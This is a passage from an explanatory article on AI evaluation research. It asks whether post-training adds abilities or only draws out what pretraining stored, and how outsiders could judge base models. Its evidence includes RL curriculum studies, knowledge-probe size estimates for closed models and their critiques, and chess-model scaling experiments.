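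### A few worked solutions before reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues tried to extend the set of problems that a model can solve. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at each of 1,948 maths problems to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the team fine-tuned the model on them. Next, they ran GRPO on a selection of problems that included some the model could not yet solve. They ran this whole cycle, which they called curriculum reinforcement learning, three times.

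A few worked solutions can make a difference because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.5%, only 4% of groups contain a success. If the worked solutions raise the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups contain one.

Cai and colleagues then measured pass@256 on MATH500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The table gives the change from each starting model in percentage points, averaged over the three tests.

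| Starting model | Plain RLVR | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Across the five models, the starting versions failed all 256 attempts at each of 538 problems. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting versions had solved.

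The average for plain RLVR agrees with Yue and colleagues. The curriculum result need not contradict them either, because the worked solutions are a small amount of distillation, so the gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. At least three of the five starting models had also been post-trained before the experiment began.

The starting scores are a bigger concern. DeepSeek's model, built for long reasoning, got 0% on the 2024 AIME on the first attempt and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. Scores this low suggest that something in the test set-up lowered the models' scores. A short limit on answer length would do this, and Cai and colleagues don't state their limit. If it was short, some of the gains could come from models learning to finish within it. The paper's tables also give some inconsistent first-attempt scores, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B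 on MATH500.

### Post-training without pretraining

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* tested how much a model can learn without pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for about 100 billion tokens on worked solutions to either maths or coding problems. They gave the same fine-tuning to Qwen's own base models, pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, and to versions they had pretrained themselves on only 10 billion. These are the 14-billion-parameter models' first-attempt scores, in percent.

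| Model | MATH-500 | Competition maths | LiveCodeBench V5 (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base, strict scoring | 13.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Raw base, relaxed scoring | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| No pretraining, fine-tuned | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| 10 billion tokens, fine-tuned | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 18 trillion tokens, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The paper puts the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining at 8 to 20%, although it is sometimes larger. At 7 billion parameters, the model with no pretraining scored 43% on the 2024 AIME and the fully pretrained one scored 67%. The last two rows may matter more for judging an unseen base, because one base had received about 1,800 times as much pretraining text as the other, yet after fine-tuning they were less than 3 points apart on competition maths. Anyone who saw only the scores after fine-tuning would greatly underestimate the difference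 in pretraining.

The answer format makes the raw base models look weaker than they are. The prompts included no worked examples, and strict scoring counted a maths answer only if it was in a box and code only if it was marked off in the requested way. A base model may solve the problem but write the answer as it would appear in a textbook or forum post. Relaxed scoring, which searched the whole output for an answer, raised the 7-billion-parameter base from 4.2% to 61.8% on MATH-500. With five attempts, that base reached 84.2%, close to the 89.2% of the fine-tuned model without pretraining. Format explains much less of the gap on harder tests. On competition maths, the same base scored 4.8% even under relaxed scoring, against 27.1% for the model without pretraining.

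The elicitation side can point out that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, both pretrained models, wrote the training solutions, so the models without pretraining learned from the products of other models' pretraining. Their skills were also narrow, since the maths models scored zero on the coding tests and the coding models scored zero on maths. The paper acknowledges that maths and code require little knowledge of the world, which favours models without pretraining, and that reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to produce some correct answers in the first place.

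The experiment shows that heavy post-training on a test's subject can produce much of the score by itself, though it doesn't show that pretraining is dispensable. Developers do post-train heavily. According to the paper, current post-training pipelines use hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining.

### What post-training takes away

In the same study, the raw base of the fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.5% on MATH-500 under relaxed scoring, but the model scored 0.1% after fine-tuning on code. Some of that drop may come from format, since a model trained only to write programs may not put its answer in a box. Even so, an outsider who tested the fine-tuned model in the usual way would conclude that its base could not do maths.

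Skill at predicting text also suffers, and this is the very thing that pretraining loss measures. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured it through compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a compression program can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. A model that predicts better makes the file smaller. Information capacity weighs the saving against the computation it required:

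information capacity = (S − H + b) / log₂ F

Here S is the uncompressed size of the text in bits per token, H is the compressed size, F is the number of arithmetic operations per token, and b is a fixed adjustment that makes models of different sizes in one family score about the same. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mixed text, S is 33.80, H is 2.87, F is 15.4 billion and b is −24, which gives 6.93/33.8, or about 0.205.

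Post-training lowered this score in the models that Yuan, Shao and Li compared. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, it fell from 0.176 to 0.160. The size and tokenizer stayed the same, so the whole drop came from worse prediction. The drop equals about 0.6 bits per token, more than the difference between the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. An estimate of the Seed-OSS base's loss from the finished model would therefore be far off. Yuan, Shao and Li drew the same conclusion about gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, saying they could not evaluate it accurately because OpenAI had not released its base.

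The paper attributes the larger drops in recent models to advanced reinforcement learning. But it compares models before and after all of post-training, so fine-tuning could have caused some of the drop. The measure is also a poor way to compare pretraining across companies, because the score depends mostly on how much text each model's tokenizer fits into a token.

A model can get worse at predicting text without losing knowledge. Training it to write helpful replies would be expected to lower the probabilities it gives to the wording of an ordinary web page. Yuan, Shao and Li themselves call pretraining loss a reliable guide to how well a model will perform after instruction tuning. This supports the elicitation view, but only people who have the base model's loss can use it.

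Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early example. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made it less so. Yet its average exam score hardly changed, as the elicitation side would expect, so post-training affected its choice of answers much less than the probabilities it gave them.

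### Recovering lost variety by prompting

Post-trained models also give less varied answers. A chat model asked several times for a joke about coffee may keep telling the same one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to the people who rank answers for training. They tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their rankings makes the most typical answers even more likely.

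Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes instead of one, each with its probability, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this undid the effect of post-training, outsiders could use it to learn something about the base model's distribution of answers.

It is hard to check whether a chat model's stated probabilities reveal those of its base model. The natural test is to compare them with the pretraining data. If a model lists US states with a probability for each, for instance, one could count how often each state appears in the text it was trained on. Developers of closed models don't publish that text, so an outsider would have to count in a public collection of web pages and assume that it is similar. Even a close match would be weak evidence, because the post-trained model writes the probabilities itself and could have learned which states people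 mention most without reproducing what its base would have said.

The extra variety may also have little to do with the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers at once, and measured the share of possible answers each method produced. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% and the original verbalized sampling prompt 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for a list can evidently restore a lot of variety, which suggests that post-training hides many answers without erasing them. But neither method shows how probable those answers were in the base model.

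Lost variety also makes pass@k curves harder to compare. *PRISM* (2026) notes that repeated samples from a post-trained model tend to follow the same few paths, which makes rarer solutions harder to find. It adds that this can come from the model's weights as well as from the sampling settings.

### What counts as a new ability

The two sides often accept the same measurements but disagree about what counts as a "new" ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so reinforcement learning can't add a new ability if "new" means that the base could never show it. Most researchers therefore call an ability new if the base fails to show it in a limited number of attempts. But a base that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence.

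If a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. This could be called elicitation, because the base model could already do each step some of the time, or a new ability, because it almost never solved the whole problem.

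The length of training matters too. Yue and colleagues' longest run involved about 460,000 attempts, or under a billion tokens if attempts averaged 2,000 tokens. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* reports that developers now use hundreds of billions of tokens in reinforcement learning alone. The shortcuts in the artificial grammar appeared only after thousands of iterations, so short runs could miss similar gains. But iterations on a tiny model and a large one aren't equivalent, and nobody has shown when a frontier model would start to find such shortcuts.

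Whether post-training appears to add abilities also depends on the task. Base models are trained on a great deal of maths, so their training data is likely to include something close to any problem on a standard maths test, and the elicitation view fits the results on those tests well. Researchers who want to show that post-training adds abilities tend to invent tasks that pretraining could not have covered. Much of the work that developers now train for, such as operating software over many steps, probably falls between these two kinds of task.

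Whichever definition is right, an outsider may not be able to tell from the finished models' scores which base model was better. A second base model that gets each of the ten steps right with probability 0.4 is about 18 times as likely as the first to solve the whole problem. If post-training brings both models to 0.9 per step, their finished scores will be identical.

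## The view that stored facts can be measured through post-training

Post-training can bring two different base models to the same maths score because a model can practise the steps of a maths problem. Practice doesn't help a model work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened. It has to guess unless it picked the fact up from its training text. If post-training adds and removes few such facts, the number a chat model can recall should be a fair guide to how many its base model had stored.

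### Why rare facts need parameters

The idea came from an informal check that Li (2026) describes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. For three years, he and a few colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his university whose challenges have eccentric Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly stated that the contest existed but made up the titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from the 2023 contest. Those titles can't be worked out by reasoning, so the later model had presumably stored them. Li turned the check into a test, IKP, which estimates a closed model's size from the rare facts it can recall.

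Each stored fact takes up some of a model's capacity. Recording the year a university opened takes about 9 bits if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, since there are about 500 possibilities and 2⁹ is 512. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) used controlled datasets of simple facts to estimate that a language model can hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The IKP paper also cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold about 220 million founding years if it stores nothing else.

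This limit can't give a model's size directly. The 1,400 questions in IKP would need only about 12,600 bits at 9 bits each, which would fit into 6,300 parameters. The questions cover a small sample of what a model knows, and nobody can count the rest. Li therefore estimated the size of closed models by comparing their scores with those of open models whose sizes are public. The theory only gives a reason to expect larger models to know more rare facts.

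There is less direct evidence that post-training teaches few rare facts. The claim is plausible for RLVR, since writing a program that passes its tests seldom requires a rare fact such as the year a museum opened. But developers now post-train on so much text that some of it must contain facts the base model had not learned.

### How much knowledge post-training removes

Post-training could also erase facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same average. The researchers therefore compared answers question by question, counting a question as forgotten if the model got it right before the training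 and wrong afterwards. They counted changes from wrong to right separately.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some of these changes come from lucky guesses. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assumed that a model picks at random among the k options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If its accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, and F is the share of questions it appears to forget, then

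adjusted forgetting = F − [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b).

The term in square brackets estimates how many questions the model first got right by luck, and (1 − b) is the chance of getting such a question wrong later. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but loses 15 right answers and gains 15 others. It probably got about 13 of its original 60 by luck, and would on average miss about 5 of those after training. Subtracting these 5 from the 15 lost answers gives an adjusted forgetting of about 10%, although the average score hasn't changed.

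The table gives adjusted forgetting for four finished models, in percentage points.

| Finished model | All questions | Liberal arts | Science and technology | "Knowledge" | "Culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | 28.8 | 32.1 | 24.8 | 33.8 | 49.9 |

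The last two columns have misleading names, so their poor results are weaker evidence against measuring stored facts than they seem. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, and "Culture" consists of one test on sport and one on film recommendations. The liberal arts questions, on subjects such as history, law and geography, are a better guide to facts. After allowing for guesses, QwQ's base model answered 82% of those questions correctly, and the finished model lost only 3 points.

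OpenMath2 did far worse. Harmon and colleagues found that training on a narrow range of material tends to cause more forgetting than training on a mixture. They also note that a wrong answer after training doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge. Some coding models, for example, embedded correct answers in a program. Flagship chat models have broad training, so they probably resemble QwQ more than OpenMath2.

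The study gives only indirect evidence that rare facts can be measured through post-training. Its models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and most of its questions were multiple choice. Recognising the right date among four is easier than recalling it, and a model may lose a rare fact more easily than one that appears in many textbooks. A direct test would ask the same models questions like Li's before and after post-training.

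### How IKP turns answers into a score

Li assembled the 1,400 questions from several sources. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. About 82% of the questions it suggested ended up in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can only write reliable questions about facts it has learned. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database, and are about facts such as the founding year of a journal or a sports club. Another 345 require a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to them, so a model can't earn full marks by guessing a common field. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other material.

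He then sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models that range from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark (Qwen3 235B) answers it correctly and the third (Qwen3 32B) does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. The tier 6 questions were chosen because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them correctly, so it necessarily does well on that tier. Li therefore gives no size estimate for it or its relatives.

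Li dropped questions whose answers a model could calculate, and questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, which often means the question is ambiguous. He also left out machine learning researchers, whose work is unusually common in training text, and researchers with very common names. A later automated check flagged 89 more questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name, and removing them left 1,311.

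Each model answers at temperature 0, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview grades the answers. A correct answer earns 1 point. Naming a researcher's field without enough supporting evidence earns half a point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. Li averages the points within each tier and then averages the seven tiers, so the hard questions count as much as the easy ones.

### From a score to a number of parameters

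To convert scores into sizes, Li fitted a straight line to the results of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. (The constant 0.242 is the value that reproduces Li's published estimates.) A model ten times larger therefore scores about 15.9 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores, an R² of 0.910. For a closed model, one solves the equation for N:

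N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584/0.159, or 3.67, and the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn, fitting the line to the other 92, and estimating the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. The 90% prediction band runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

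The true uncertainty for closed models is probably larger. Before fitting the line, Li excluded open models that refused an extreme number of questions or that post-training had damaged, and an outsider can't be sure a closed model would have passed the same screening. Very few open models have a trillion or more parameters, so estimates in the trillions depend heavily on extending the line. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among the 41 such models in the calibration set, total size accounted for only 67% of the variation.

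The largest errors show roughly how much post-training can change an estimate. The method's estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, based on its score, is about four times the model's real size. Its estimate for Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia made by giving Llama 3.1 further post-training, is seven times the real size. The two models share a base, but their estimates differ by nearly a factor of two.

### Comparing models released years apart

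An outsider who wants to follow pretraining over several years needs a test on which old and new models of the same size score about the same. Most benchmarks don't meet that need. According to the Densing Law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the capability that developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles roughly every three and a half months. If that held for rare facts, a new model would match one twice its size from three and a half months earlier. Doubling a model's size raises its IKP score by about 4.5 points, so scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month.

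Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed model size, the score rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. He also gathered developers' published scores on other benchmarks and fitted the same kind of line to them. The table's third column gives the share of variation in each benchmark's scores that model size explains, and the fourth gives the share for IKP on the same models.

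| Test | Open models | R² with size | IKP's R² on the same models | Rise at fixed size (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rise by about 2 points a month among models of equal size, so two such models released a year apart would differ by about 24 points. An outsider who took that gap as a sign of size would be badly wrong. MMLU-Pro is known as a knowledge test, and raw base models already score close to the attainable level on it. Its scores still drift by almost 10 points a year, so many of its questions evidently require more than recall.

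SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, gives results much like IKP's. This suggests that the flat trend is a property of stored facts rather than a result of how Li chose his questions, though ten models are too few to be sure. SimpleQA is less useful for comparing the newest models, because Li reports that their scores are approaching its ceiling. IKP still has room for higher scores, since the best models answer only 22 to 28% of tier 7 questions correctly, some of them by lucky guesses.

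The flat trend is also the best available evidence that post-training teaches few rare facts. Developers greatly expanded post-training between 2023 and 2026, but scores for models of a given size hardly changed. However, a rise in refusals over the same period could have hidden a modest gain.

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the time analysis from the first version of Li's paper in several ways, such as by allowing for differences between developers and by removing the landmark models. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts.

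A flat average still leaves room for error over long periods. If the true rise were 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's interval, a model would gain 4 points in a year without growing, and its estimated size would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

### When a model declines to answer

Post-training strongly affects how readily a model says it doesn't know. IKP gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so a more cautious model looks smaller. Under the equation, if two scores differ by d, the estimated sizes differ by a factor of 10^(d/0.159). A 10-point fall caused only by refusals (d = 0.10) divides the estimate by about 4.3, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would appear to have about 235 billion.

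Successive versions of Claude Opus show an even larger fall. Without thinking mode, their results were as follows.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li thinks the later versions' lower scores are more likely due to far more frequent refusals than to a smaller model. Taken literally, the figures would mean that Anthropic made its flagship more than five times smaller in two releases. The drop of 11.6 points corresponds to roughly 150 questions. When he subtracts a small penalty for wrong answers, a change that favours cautious models, the expected order largely returns. Refusals are therefore a good explanation, but this doesn't establish that they account for the whole fall.

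The evidence that refusals lower the score is clearer in the Claude Sonnet line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the tier 5 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which by the equation corresponds to a drop from 1.1 trillion parameters to about 49 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the next version 22 times smaller.

Li says that the estimates for cautious models are lower bounds. This is true of the effect of refusals, since answering more questions could only raise the score. But other errors can push an estimate up, as the sevenfold overestimate for Nemotron-70B shows, so the estimates aren't strict lower bounds on size. The test's wording may also encourage refusals, because each question about a researcher ends by telling the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Requiring a best guess might recover some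 of the hidden knowledge, but it would also produce more lucky guesses.

### Testing the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Their estimated sizes are 1.1 and 4.7 trillion parameters, so GPT-5.5 appears to be about 4.3 times larger. Li interprets this as a real increase in scale after a series of GPT-5 releases of similar size.

Each of the two estimates has a 90% band of a factor of 3.2 in either direction. If their errors were independent, the band for the ratio would be a factor of 3.2^√2, or about 5.2, in either direction. It would then run from 0.8 to 22, so GPT-5.5 is probably larger, but the result doesn't quite exclude equal sizes.

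The two errors may well be correlated, because both models come from OpenAI. If the company's training text covers computer science unusually well, both estimates will be too high, and the errors will mostly cancel in the ratio. Similar refusal behavior in both models would also make errors cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the band for the ratio would shrink to a factor of 3.2 either way, from 1.3 to 14, and an increase in size would be fairly well established. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the correlation, and the Claude results show that a developer can change its models' refusal behavior sharply from one release to the next.

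Other pairs of OpenAI models give smaller ratios. OpenAI offers "Pro" versions, which Li believes differ from the ordinary ones mainly in post-training and in the computation they use to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 77.8% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The original GPT-5 scored 75.8%, higher than GPT-5.4, and the ratio from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is 2.7. All three comparisons show an increase, so stored knowledge probably grew, but the estimated size of the increase depends a lot on which model one starts from.

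### The same weights with and without thinking

Turning on thinking mode often changes how a model answers without changing the model itself, so a good measure of stored facts should give nearly the same result with it on or off. Li compared 30 models both ways and found that thinking raised the score by 2.3 points on average, equivalent to having about 1.4 times the parameters. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all in tier 7. That pattern fits his view that a longer answer helps a model find facts it already has.

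The effect of thinking varied much more between models than the average suggests. Thinking raised the scores of 18 of the 30 models, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 17.3-point gain corresponds to a twelvefold difference in estimated size. Li attributes many of the losses to extra refusals. His main table of closed models uses whichever version scored higher, which reduces that problem but favours models that were tested in both modes.

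### How the estimates changed between versions of the paper

The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, twice the current figure. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the results from Li's code and found that the code also raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said that it did not. Small models guess wrongly on most of the hard questions, so this rule raised their scores a lot. Without it, the score gap between small and large open models is wider, so each extra point represents less extra size and the estimates for the frontier models fall.

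They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They take the large change as a sign that the method can't yet support such estimates, and they don't present the new figure as the model's real size.

In a reply, Li accepted the criticism and published estimates under several scoring rules. These are four of them, all based on the same 89 open models.

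| Scoring rule | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point off for a wrong answer, negative tiers raised to zero | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| 1 point off, negative tiers kept | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1.0 | 0.784 |
| Half a point off, negative tiers kept | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.7 | 0.878 |
| Nothing off | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.5 | 0.908 |

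The ratio between the two models' estimated sizes is no more stable than the estimates themselves. GPT-5.5 can look 4.5 times as large as Opus 4.7 or exactly the same size, depending on how the scoring treats a wrong guess. The rule that fits the open models best isn't necessarily right for closed models. Sturb and LawrenceC found that a quarter-point penalty fitted the open models better than any of these rules, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too small to them.

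The current version doesn't penalize wrong answers, because this leaves fewer choices to the researcher. Under that rule, Li's reply estimated GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters, while the current paper estimates 4.7 trillion. Removing the 89 faulty questions can't explain much of the difference, since Li reports that this changed individual estimates by less than 5%. The slightly larger set of open models may explain some of it.

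Li is the paper's sole author and the chief scientist of Pine AI, an AI assistant start-up. He wrote in the reply that he and his AI agents had produced the first version in about four days, without outside review, and that IKP "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper presents its results as rough bands instead. A coding agent also did much of the work on that version under his direction. Other researchers can check the paper more easily than most such work, because the answers to individual questions are public, according to AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford database. Publication also means that a developer could train a model on the questions, by accident or on purpose. Li suggests drawing new questions from the same sources when that becomes a concern.

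### What a size estimate leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of size would not show how good a base model is. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in 2023, scores 62.2% on IKP, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. Refusals explain part of that result, but another reason is that the test has little to do with reasoning or programming.

Size also doesn't show how much computation went into pretraining. For a mixture of experts, that depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and on the length of the training text. IKP mainly tracks the total number of parameters, which can be many times higher than the number used for each token, so two base models with the same score could have been trained with very different amounts of computation.

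The choice of training text also affects the score. Li found that models are much more accurate on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and much less accurate on the founding years of towns. He suggests that every citation repeats a journal's name and helps pin down its dates, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. A developer that trained on more academic text could therefore raise a model's score without making the model larger. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis expected developers to stop using capacity on very obscure facts, since few customers pay for them. If so, the method would increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

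Improvements in pretraining can also leave a model's knowledge of rare facts almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues added mathematical text late in pretraining, which more than tripled a small model's later score on grade-school maths. The text added no parameters and probably contained few dates of museums or bridges, so IKP would probably have rated the base models with and without it about the same.

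## How closely a finished model's performance follows its pretraining

How many rare facts a model knows is a poor guide to its maths or coding ability, so an outsider who wants to know how well a base model could reason has to start from the finished model's scores. If better pretraining improves finished models by a predictable amount, the outsider can use those scores to calculate how good the base model is. Pretraining and finished performance should be closely related if the elicitation view is right. If post-training changes models as much as critics of that view believe, the relationship should be loose and should shift whenever post-training methods change.

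### A chess model that goes through every stage of training

Each measurement of this relationship takes a pretraining run and a post-training run, so collecting dozens for ordinary language models is very expensive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess instead. The models use the Qwen3 architecture but read and write only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

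In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. For SFT, the researchers had a pretrained model propose several continuations of a position, then joined these into a reasoning trace and added the best one as the answer. They then used GRPO to train the models on puzzles with one correct solution each, rewarding a model only if it found every move.

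Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. They took checkpoints of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) through the same SFT and then through reinforcement learning, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. During each RL run, the score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute spent:

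R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, and C is the reinforcement learning (RL) compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. R_ref is the fitted line's value at C_ref, and B is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. If R_ref is 0.24 and B is 0.04, the model scores 24% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and 20% after 10¹⁹. The straight line approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it can't continue indefinitely.

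Both R_ref and B depend on pretraining. On puzzles of medium difficulty, R_ref follows the pretraining loss L:

R_ref = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

A base model with a loss of 0.50 should therefore reach about 24%, and one with a loss of 0.45 about 43%. This curve accounts for 98% of the variation in R_ref. B depends mostly on the number of pretraining tokens and less on model size. Models with more pretraining therefore scored higher and gained more from each further increase in RL.

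Shen and colleagues tested these formulas by leaving out each run in turn, refitting to the other 35 and predicting the missing run. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point using the measured loss, and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and number of tokens. Predicting larger models from smaller ones was harder. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models, the typical error for those models was 4.8 points, which is large given that many scores are below 30%.

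Pretraining loss tracked scores more closely after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, when it accounted for 70% of the variation. The extra stage of training therefore made the base model easier to judge from the finished one. However, every run used the same puzzles and the same algorithm. Results from two companies with different RL methods would not be as comparable.

Shen and colleagues also estimated where scores would level off with unlimited RL, but only for the 20-million-parameter models, which were small enough to train for the time this required. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation in them. This is the study's best evidence that pretraining loss predicts attainable performance, though it rests on ten runs of one very small model.

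The pass@16 results support using repeated attempts to judge a base model. In the three larger model sizes, reinforcement learning (RL) barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than spending the same compute on RL did. A finished model's pass@16 would therefore depend less than its first-attempt score on how much RL its developer had used.

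### What reinforcement learning did on easy and hard puzzles

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability a model gave to each one. They followed a 50-million-parameter model through 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the correct move on easy puzzles was usually already among the model's three most likely moves, and reinforcement learning then raised its probability.

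On harder puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often raised the probability of the most likely wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. By the end of RL, the correct move was the most likely, but a different wrong move still had substantial probability.

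These results support both sides of the dispute over whether RL adds abilities. If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, you should be able to reproduce most of the change by raising all the model's move probabilities to a single power, as in Karan and Du's sampling method. But the best single power removed only 17% of the difference between the move probabilities before and after RL. A finished model's success on hard problems may therefore depend on changes that you would not have predicted from its base model's preferences, even when the average score follows the loss closely.

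### The same test with mathematical text

Shen and colleagues then checked the pattern on a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on a corpus that was 70% mathematical text and took 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) on maths problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher afterwards and improved faster during RL. As in chess, the relationship became closer as RL compute increased.

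All 14 checkpoints came from one main pretraining run, so they differed mainly in how much of the same text the model had been trained on. Rival base models also differ in size, data and architecture, and the experiment can't show how well loss would predict their finished scores. Shen and colleagues also discovered a mistake that affected the chess results. They had not applied a setting for longer inputs during SFT, which lowered scores after SFT, particularly for smaller models. Some of the apparent benefit of model size may come from that mistake.

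### How high a given compute budget can reach

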